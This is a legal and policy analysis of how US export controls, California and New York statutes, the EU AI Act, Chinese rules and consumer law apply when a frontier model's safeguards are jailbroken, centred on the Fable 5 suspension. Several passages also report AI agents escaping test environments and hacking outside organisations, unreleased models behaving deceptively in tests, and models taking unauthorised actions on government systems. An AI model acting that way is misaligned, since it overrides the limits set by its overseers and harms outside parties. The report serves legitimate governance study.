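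The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the result as "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". This is somewhat too broad, because two cases in one month do not show that every new model needs permission. It does fit GPT-5.6, whose developer waited for official approval before a general launch. A developer in that position has less protection than one applying for a formal licence, because it has no published criteria to meet, no deadline for the government's answer and no decision to appeal.

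### How the export-control letter worked

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Companies normally learn which exports need a licence from published regulations. The requirement in the letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that usually comes before a new rule.

The Commerce Department had often used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that those letters usually named specific customers and often came before broader public rules. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national, which Just Security calls unprecedented.

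He cited two legal provisions. Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a foreign military intelligence service will use an item. A provision in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Commerce Department had never used the second provision against an AI model already on sale, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

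The letter covered sending the models out of the United States, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to a foreign person inside the United States. The last is called a "deemed export". If an American company shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in California, the regulations treat this as an export to China, because the engineer could take the knowledge home. American citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign.

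Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, and asking them would not have fully solved the problem, because many customers reach its models through other companies' products. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that a foreign employee at an American firm could use a model indirectly through an internal tool, a coding platform or an automated agent. If the maker of the homework tutor had to exclude all foreign pupils, it might know that a school in Ohio held the account but not which pupil was typing. The safest course would be to switch off the tutor for everyone if a single mistake could lead to prosecution.

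Under the Export Control Reform Act, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The department can also impose civil fines without a criminal trial. A company that kept serving users worldwide could commit many violations within an hour, so Anthropic could not easily continue while it argued about the law.

The letter did not order Anthropic to fix the jailbreak, and it would stay in force until BIS sent another letter. Patching the classifiers could help persuade officials to send one, but a patch had no legal effect by itself.

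### Whether using a model is an export

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the government's authority plausible but uncertain. He distinguishes three things that the government might be controlling, which have very different consequences for a jailbreak.

| What counts as the export | Foreigners affected | Main legal difficulty | Relevance of a jailbreak |
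|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Mainly Anthropic staff who work with them | Ordinary users never receive the weights | None |
| Dangerous answers | Users who could obtain them | The letter named whole models, not particular answers | It lets users obtain the answers, so a good patch would weaken the government's case |
| Any use of the model | All users | Export law has not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software | It gives officials a reason to act, but does not make use an export |

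The weights are the easiest to treat as technology, because someone who copied them would have the technology itself. The second theory relies on the regulations' definition of technology, which includes information necessary to develop or use controlled items. A model's instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might qualify. Rozenshtein argues that a ban on all foreign use would then have to be justified as prevention, on the grounds that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block such answers. Anthropic and the officials disagreed about whether the safeguards could.

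Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. A deemed export requires the company to "release" technology to a foreigner. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, the source code or the model's design. If that is not a release, the department had no authority to restrict foreign users inside the United States.

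The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. In response, the essay compares distillation to reconstructing ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the regulations exclude that version from the deemed-export rule. The comparison is helpful but not decisive, since distillation might be much easier than reconstructing a large program, and a court could find that difference important.

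The provision on military intelligence is also a poor match for a worldwide ban. It concerns users linked to a defined group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while Lutnick's letter also covered nurses in Canada and civil servants in Britain. Officials could justify the ban's breadth by saying that Anthropic had no way to identify the dangerous users, but a court would still have to decide whether the provision allows so broad a ban.

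In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes the vote as a sign that the House did not think existing law covered such use. If the bill became law, the government would have a much stronger basis for a letter like Lutnick's, provided the model itself counted as controlled technology.

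### Challenging the letter

Anthropic could have applied for a licence through BIS's online portal. But Lutnick, quoted in News Times, required an "individually-validated license", which suits a shipment to a known buyer far better than a service with hundreds of millions of users. By applying, Anthropic would also have accepted the government's claim that it needed a licence. Anthropic complied and negotiated instead.

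On 23 June, another company, Legion Legaltech, filed a lawsuit in federal court in Washington that could have tested whether using a model is an export. It argued that the models and their answers could count as "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. Export law has no identical protection, though it exempts software that a company has widely disseminated. Anthropic might have relied on that exemption, but the argument fits poorly with the claim that users never receive the model.

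The Export Control Reform Act creates another obstacle for any company that sues, because it exempts most decisions made under it from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies in court. The company would probably have to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, and a judge might hesitate to second-guess officials on national security. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion Legaltech sued, which removed the most urgent reason for a court to decide the question. The next developer to get such a letter will probably face the same uncertainty.

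### Using export controls against a jailbreak

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds the government's case persuasive. Export controls have always covered software and knowledge as well as goods, and a frontier model has both civilian and military uses. If officials believed that a jailbreak gave foreigners access to dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical dispute later. The government also had few alternatives, because no federal statute let it order a developer to repair a safeguard.

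The strongest argument for this power is speed. A legislature or court could not have acted within a day, and a serious jailbreak can do harm in much less time. But a power to act first is safe only if someone reviews the evidence soon afterwards. In June, the same officials who imposed the controls decided when to lift them, and they published neither their evidence nor the standard Anthropic had to meet.

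Export law is also poorly suited to this danger. A jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal and a foreign spy, but the law distinguishes between them by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have obeyed the letter and still left the jailbreak available to every user in the United States. The letter also covered Mythos 5, even though a way around Fable 5's classifiers was not evidence of a new problem with Mythos 5, which had fewer classifiers by design.

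The controls may have slowed the repair. Rozenshtein warned on 15 June that barring foreign employees from a model could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix it. Anthropic's foreign employees had no access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, until Lutnick exempted them in the later letter that Tech Policy Press quotes.

The R Street Institute objects that export controls need physical chokepoints, such as warehouses where inspectors can check serial numbers. This argument holds up well for weights that anyone can download, but less well for Fable 5, which ran on servers that Anthropic could control and switched off within hours. The government easily enforced the ban, but it could not enforce a narrower one that left Americans with access.

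Other critics worry about how officials choose their targets. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns that developers can lose a flagship product under criteria the public has never seen. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber abilities. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. His reaction does not show why Lutnick acted, and Amazon's finding gave officials a reason unrelated to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. But because the government never published that reason, it had no good way to rebut the suspicion that the dispute had motivated the controls.

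### Proposals for a statutory process

Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to stop a dangerous model. In an essay published days before the letter, Amodei called for a power "to block or deter deployment" of a frontier model if third-party assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The June action met these conditions only partly, at best. Amazon was a third party and had found a real flaw, but it was also Anthropic's investor and competitor, and no independent assessor had published a judgement of the risk.

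The administration defends its action as a last resort. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of having "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". If the danger was as serious as he believed, officials could hardly have waited for Congress to design a process. His defence answers Amodei's wider point less well, because a statute can allow emergency action and still require officials to give reasons afterwards.

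The Center for American Progress proposes roughly this combination. It wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It objects to the secrecy of the action against Mythos but accepts that the action itself may have been legitimate, which makes the objection more convincing.

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

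| Proposal | What it would add | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | Introduced and since revised; not law |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Put forward; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

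For a model already on general release, the shared power to block is the most relevant. A regulator could use it to tell a developer to fix a jailbreak or lose the right to offer the model. Approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, would come too early to deal with a flaw found later, unless the regulator could also suspend its approval. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have no binding federal standard to show that its safeguards were good enough, so the outcome of a dispute like the one in June could still depend on whose view of the risk prevailed.

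The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators could help settle factual disputes, because an evaluator inside the company could watch staff reproduce a jailbreak and test the patch. The liability rule would be less useful, because it concerns a model's unintended effects on outsiders, while a jailbreak usually involves deliberate misuse. Most of the draft's measures would also take effect only after 18 months.

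All three would need to pass both houses and get the president's signature. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, so supporters will almost certainly have to start again in the next Congress.

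## Statutes that bind developers to their frameworks

Congress has not passed a law on safety frameworks, but California and the European Union have laws in force that cover them, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Someone reporting a jailbreak needs to know whether each law requires the developer to follow its own framework, to tell the authorities about the jailbreak, or to fix it to keep the model on the market. The two American states mostly enforce whatever the developer has written in its framework, while EU law comes closer to requiring a fix.

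### California's SB 53

California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, and it took effect the following January. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The main duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

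A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. These include capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the response to what the Act calls critical safety incidents. The Act does not mention jailbreaks or set a minimum standard for safeguards. A developer could therefore cover all ten subjects without including a procedure for repairing a safeguard that fails after release.

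The strength of the duty to comply depends on how the developer worded its framework. If the maker of the homework tutor promised to block a reported prompt within seven days and took a month, it would have broken the law. If it promised only to keep improving its protections, the state would struggle to prove a breach. OpenAI might violate its promise that incidents are "remediated as appropriate" by ignoring a confirmed incident, but a slow repair would be hard to challenge. The Act gives developers a reason to promise less, because they can be penalized for breaking a specific promise that they were free not to make.

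It may also be unclear which document is binding. Anthropic addresses legal requirements in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the Act defines a framework by its content, as written protocols for managing catastrophic risks. California could argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy also fits this definition, and Anthropic could reply that it published another document to comply with the Act.

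The Act requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It does not stop the developer from weakening a promise in the framework after an awkward report.

The ban on misleading statements may be more useful against an unfixed jailbreak. A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. If a company confirmed a universal jailbreak for biological weapons and then advertised its safeguards as reliably blocking such requests, it would have trouble relying on the Act's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The company could avoid the problem by saying less, and it is unclear whether the ban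 would require it to correct a claim that was true when made.

Only California's Attorney General can sue for these violations. Penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, but the Act does not specify whether a breach that lasts a month counts as one violation or 30. It also gives no official the power to order a patch or take a model off the market.

The Act protects employees more than outside researchers. A developer may not use a contract to stop staff responsible for critical safety risks from telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also let those staff report such dangers anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on its investigation. Someone who finds the same danger through a bug bounty has neither right under the Act, and may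 have signed an NDA.

### Whether a tester's jailbreak is reportable in California

Suppose a tester finds a universal jailbreak that makes a frontier model give detailed instructions for a biological weapon. The tester tells only the developer, and nobody uses the instructions. The developer has to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, but the Act recognises only four kinds:

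- Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury. The tester used the model normally and never touched the weights.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Here there was no harm.
- The developer loses control of the model, causing death or injury. That did not happen either.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. In a jailbreak it is usually the user who tricks the model.

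The developer therefore doesn't have to report the jailbreak, however dangerous the answers are. Deception by the model is the only kind of incident it must report when no actual harm has occurred, and it doesn't have to report deception during tests designed to provoke it.

Many harmful uses of a jailbreak would also go unreported. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by committing a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or by evading human control. A hacker who gets attack code from a jailbroken model and runs the attack personally would probably fall outside all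 three.

The Amazon researchers directed Fable 5 themselves, so the technique they reported would not have been a critical safety incident, even if the government was right about how dangerous it was. That could change if someone used the technique to launch an AI agent that attacked a power grid without human supervision.

The Act is stricter than Anthropic's severity scale on one point. It excludes risks from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form, but only from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can cite a textbook or a search engine but not a rival's chatbot, so two companies can't excuse their flaws by pointing to each other's models. Anthropic's comparison with eight other models would not have met this exception, although it could still have helped to show that Fable 5 had not materially contributed to a harm.

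A developer must report a qualifying incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, but they must explain why the event meets the definition, and the office may choose not to review their reports.

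Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office will publish anonymised, combined information about them every year from January 2027. Readers may be able to learn from it how common serious incidents are, but they won't be able to tell how long a particular company took to fix one.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers. The amendment making those changes became law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced most of the original text with provisions close to California's.

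The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's computing and revenue thresholds. It also imposes the same duty to comply with a published framework and the same ban on misleading statements, and it lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident. A tester's jailbreak that harms nobody is therefore not reportable in New York either.

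The main differences are these:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| What the framework must contain | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten |
| Deadline for an ordinary incident report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
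| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Power to add reporting duties | None for that office | The new office may consider further reporting and publication rules |

New York's rule-making power may be the most important difference for jailbreaks. The office could try to require reports of serious bypasses that have not yet caused harm, without waiting for the legislature. The bill lets the office add requirements that serve safety and transparency, and its list of examples is not exhaustive. The office could cite this language if a developer objected that such a rule would undo the narrow definition lawmakers chose.

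The original Act was considerably broader. According to a law firm's briefing on Mondaq, it required developers to report any event suggesting that a model could cause critical harm within 72 hours, even if the model had not yet done so. The Act's examples included critical failures of a developer's controls, so a universal jailbreak for biological weapons might well have qualified. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 also barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A prosecutor could have argued that this covered a model with a serious, unfixed jailbreak. The amendment removed both provisions.

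The remaining condition on deployment is administrative. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement covers the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, and the developer renews it every two years or when the information materially changes. The civil penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, even if the developer's safeguards are excellent. Because the condition does not depend on safety, a company with a current statement can keep a jailbroken model on the market.

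The amended text of New York's RAISE Act does not require developers to audit their safety protocols. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the final Act dropped third-party audits. Some commentary makes the law sound stricter than it now is. For example, JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes implementing and auditing safety protocols as a condition of deployment.

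### Federal limits on the state laws

The Trump administration opposes much state regulation of AI, and the president signed an executive order against it in December 2025. According to JD Supra, the order does not itself override state law. Any challenge would require further action by a federal agency or a court case, so companies should assume that both states' requirements remain fully in force. No federal statute or court ruling appears to have limited either law by early December 2026, and the main federal bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

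SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. New York's amended text has no similar exception for contracts. Both states can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict.

### The EU's continuing duty to reduce risk

The EU AI Act goes further because its main duty does not depend on what a developer has promised. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks such as those to public health, safety and security. The duty covers risks from a model's development, release and use, so it continues after the model is generally available.

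The article does not explain how good a safeguard must be. To comply, a developer can follow a voluntary code drafted by independent experts or show the European Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The code, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), calls for safeguards "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and gives jailbreaking as an example. Every signatory must also assess the risk of cyberattacks. The Code therefore covers the subject of the Fable 5 dispute, which the thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy do not.

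The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant to jailbreaks. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. All three still have to meet the Act's requirements for any covered model they offer in the EU.

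A signatory that receives a report of a serious jailbreak should proceed as follows:

1. Consider the report as part of its monitoring after release.
2. Decide whether the jailbreak materially undermines its recorded reasons for thinking the model's risks acceptable. One relevant sign is a "near miss", which the Code treats separately from a serious incident.
3. If it does, carry out a full new risk assessment and update the model's safety report within a reasonable time. The Commission's AI Office must get the updated report within five business days of its approval.
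4. If the risks are no longer acceptable, or soon won't be, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", strengthen the safeguards and assess the risks again before proceeding.

The fourth step comes from Measure 4.2 of the Code, which comes closer than any other provision in these laws to requiring a developer to fix a serious jailbreak or stop offering the model. It covers models already on the market and applies even if nobody has been harmed.

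It still leaves the initial decision to the developer. Each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them to the AI Office. The signatory must also include a safety margin that allows for people getting around its safeguards, so one bypass need not make the risk unacceptable. Anthropic could have argued in June that the Amazon jailbreak added almost no risk and that Measure 4.2 therefore required no patch. A regulator who rejected Anthropic's comparison with other models could have reached the opposite conclusion under the same rule.

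Governments' requests are not guaranteed to affect a company's decisions either. A signatory must describe in its framework "whether and, if so, by what process" input from outsiders, including governments, affects its decisions to proceed. A company could satisfy this requirement by honestly stating that such input has no effect, but officials would at least know that before a dispute began.

The Code gives some outside testers more freedom than the companies' bug bounties do. Signatories must offer suitable independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is similar to or safer than one already shown to be safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. They may delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days only in exceptional circumstances, such as when publication would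 materially increase the risk. That exception would probably justify withholding a working universal jailbreak for longer.

Anthropic's biology bounty requires participants to keep a jailbreak secret even after the company has fixed it. If they count as independent evaluators under the Code, that restriction is hard to reconcile with the 30-day limit. If they don't, the Code may not protect them.

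### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 55 also requires developers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Code turns this into deadlines, which run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
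- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

The developer then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The reports must explain the cause, including any failure of the safeguards, and what the developer has done in response.

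A controlled test that caused none of these outcomes would not normally be a serious incident. However, the law firm Latham & Watkins considers the criteria for reporting serious incidents unresolved, and another firm, Freshfields, notes that the Commission's draft guidance on such incidents covers only high-risk AI systems under a different article. The AI Office can still learn of a harmless jailbreak through an updated safety report, which neither American state requires.

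The examples below use invented events to compare the deadlines.

| Event | California | New York from 2027 | EU signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tester gets past the safeguards and causes no harm | None | None | No incident report, but possibly an updated safety report |
| A hacker uses a jailbroken model to help break into a bank, doing $50 million of damage | None | None | Five days, if the breach is serious |
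| A jailbroken AI agent attacks companies unsupervised, doing $2 billion of damage | 15 days | 72 hours | Five days, or two if it seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure |
| Someone makes a biological weapon with a jailbroken model's expert help and kills 60 people | 15 days, or 24 hours if more lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if more lives are in imminent danger | 10 days |

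In the second case, New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than the EU's five days, but it never starts. The incident falls outside the law's definitions because the damage is far below $1 billion and a person carried out the attack.

### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission could not enforce these duties during the Fable 5 dispute because its powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, a month after the model returned. It calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use formal powers if those are not enough. For companies that signed the Code, it says it will focus on whether they adhere to it.

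If a developer disputed a jailbreak, the AI Office could start by requesting documents. The European Commission's *Article 92* would then allow it to evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission may appoint independent experts for the evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code. Such an evaluation could have tested whether the Amazon technique helped Fable 5 find flaws that weaker models missed.

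*Article 93* lets the European Commission request safeguards if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The article does not expressly require an evaluation before this more drastic request, although every request must be necessary and appropriate. If the developer offers to fix the problem during talks, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. A promise to patch a jailbreak could therefore become enforceable even if it was not in the developer's framework.

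Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a Commission request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, far more than California's $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a developer for breaching the Act's duties in the first place.

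Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and let the company respond, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Anthropic had no comparable hearing before Lutnick's letter took effect. These protections also slow the process. The articles set no deadline for the whole process, and a developer may well have patched a jailbreak before the Commission finishes investigating. The Commission's powers are likely to be more useful when a developer refuses to act or when the flaw is in the design of its safeguards.

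The Commission may soon use its powers for the first time against Anthropic and OpenAI, but over a different problem. In summer 2026, AI agents at both companies got out of test environments and hacked outside organisations. The Commission had already sent both companies requests for information when Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered the case in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

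Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, also reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts models used for research before their release. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the companies might still have failed to assess risks properly during internal research. That dispute would matter much less for a jailbreak like Fable 5's, because the model was already on the market.

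### China's duty to correct illegal output

China regulates model output more directly. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and do not require a safety framework. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report the matter to the authorities.

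A provider's duty to act depends on whether the content is illegal, not on how much the jailbreak helps an attacker. A single illegal answer could trigger this duty even if every other model would give the same answer. A provider must also run a complaints channel, publish its procedure and response times, and tell people the outcome of their complaints. Most of these measures would also be useful to researchers reporting jailbreaks to American companies.

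But the duty serves censorship as well as safety. Forbidden content includes calls to subvert state power and material that harms the country's image, so a provider may have to suppress political criticism as promptly as instructions for a weapon. The final rules set no fixed deadline for a correction, although a 2023 draft had given providers three months to stop a model from generating the same content again. If a provider refuses to correct the problem, or the case is serious, the authorities can suspend its service.

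### The three questions answered

| Law | Must the developer follow its own framework? | Must it report a jailbreak that has caused no harm? | Must it fix a jailbreak to keep the model on the market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer | No | No, though it must keep any promise in its framework to fix one |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Yes, if it is a large frontier developer | No, unless the new office adds such a rule | No, though it must keep any promise in its framework and have a current disclosure statement |
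| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Signatories commit to doing so; other developers must show that they comply with the Act in another way | Not normally as a serious incident; signatories may have to tell the AI Office in an updated safety report | Signatories must if the jailbreak makes the risk unacceptable; the Commission can request a fix or withdrawal from any covered developer, backed by fines |
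| China's Interim Measures | They require no framework | Yes, if the provider finds that it produced illegal content | The provider must correct illegal output, and the authorities can suspend the service if it refuses |

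## Enforcement through consumer law, company boards and outside scrutiny

The California and New York laws let developers promise little, and they exempt smaller developers from most requirements. Someone who wants to hold a company to its public statements may therefore have to rely on general consumer law, a lawsuit, the company's board or bad publicity.

### When a broken promise is deceptive

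The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) explained that it has to show three things:

- The company said something, left something out or did something that is likely to mislead customers.
- Customers who interpret it in the misleading way are being reasonable.
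- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what customers buy or how they use it.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company actually deceived anyone. It counts failing to perform a promised service as a deceptive practice, and it treats explicit claims and significant safety claims as material.

If the maker of the homework tutor advertised that it would block any reported trick within seven days, then left one open for a month while still running the advertisement, the FTC would have a fairly simple case. If the maker had promised only to keep improving its protections, it could point to almost any improvement as proof that it had kept its word. The FTC also generally ignores exaggerations that ordinary customers don't take seriously, and honest opinions whose limits customers understand. A developer that says it "believes" its safeguards are strong is therefore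 fairly safe from the FTC, unless it doesn't believe this or misrepresents its evidence.

Vague wording does not protect a company completely. *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary* argues that the FTC can enforce AI companies' voluntary commitments because it considers the overall message to an ordinary consumer, not to a contracts lawyer. The agency has brought hundreds of cases over privacy policies on this basis, but most were settled, so judges have tested the approach in fewer of them. If reasonable customers could understand a claim in two ways and one is false, the company is liable for the false one. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the FTC still warns AI companies against burying disclosures in their terms of service, so a developer that advertises unbreakable safeguards could not count on a caveat deep inside its framework to protect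 it.

Showing that a framework matters to customers is harder, since few of them read one. The International Center for Law & Economics examined what major AI providers tell the public and concluded that the FTC may lack a viable deception case against them. Its analysis concerned a proposed FTC policy on the accuracy of AI answers, so the conclusion applies only indirectly to safety promises. Advertising is usually a better basis for a deception claim than a framework because its purpose is to influence customers.

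The FTC could also act over information that a developer omits. It has found companies deceptive for selling hazardous or systematically defective products without adequate disclosure, and it considers that another agency's finding about a product may be material. If CAISI told a developer that its safeguards had failed and the developer kept advertising them as reliable, the FTC could use CAISI's finding against the developer. But an omission is deceptive only if it makes something else misleading, so a developer that makes few claims has less to correct.

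In theory, the FTC could argue that leaving a known jailbreak unfixed is unfair in itself, without relying on a company's promise. Its current leadership seems unlikely to make that argument. Mondaq's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence* describes how the agency set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, because it no longer wanted to treat a tool as illegal just for its potential use in fraud. The FTC now concentrates on false claims about AI products.

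Even a successful case may not lead to a fine. For a first deceptive statement, the FTC usually obtains an order requiring the company to stop, and it can seek penalties if the company later breaks the order.

### The FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in summer 2026. The investigation became public on 30 September, one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). On 14 October the agency sent each company a civil subpoena more than 50 pages long. The agency requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas but declined to comment further (CBS News, 2026,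 *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

The agency acted after unreleased models hacked websites and behaved deceptively in tests. This is a different problem from a jailbreak, but the agency's request for documents on safeguards could cover jailbreak reports too. It also asked for marketing materials, so it can compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew. If an internal message confirmed a universal jailbreak a week before an advertisement called the safeguards reliable, that would be strong evidence of deception.

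On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Its spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC had not announced a finding against either company by early December.

The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force. In October, after Anthropic's models took unauthorised actions on government systems, the group responded with what Curi calls an industry-wide mandate to notify the government immediately of incidents and remediate them. Curi's report mentions no statute that would make this a federal duty to fix flaws. It also does not define an incident, so an unfixed jailbreak that nobody has misused might not count. It is unclear what would happen to a company that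 refused.

### States, courts, investors and customers

State attorneys general can enforce their states' consumer laws without waiting for the FTC. A group of them sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) had reported a joint state investigation in June, days after the company filed to sell shares to the public. The main obstacle to applying these laws to a jailbreak is that they protect customers, and a hospital hit by a cyberattack may never have used the model. A state would probably have to argue that customers had paid for safeguards they did not get.

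The hospital could sue for negligence instead. It would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. A jailbreak report helps to show a lack of reasonable care, because a developer that has received one can hardly argue that the danger was unforeseeable. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent, a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947.

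The hypothetical five-day repair from earlier shows how this could work. With a 1% added chance of a successful attack per use, sending security requests to a weaker model cost $6 million and prevented $9 million of expected damage, so a developer that left the model unchanged would look careless. Suspending the model cost $24 million and prevented $10 million, so a court using this test would probably not require it. In real cases the figures would be less certain, and each side would hire experts to dispute them.

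Causation is the bigger obstacle, because a criminal carried out the attack and the developer could argue that the criminal would have got the same help from another model. Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with eight other models would be useful evidence for that defence. The hospital might also struggle to find out which model the attacker had used.

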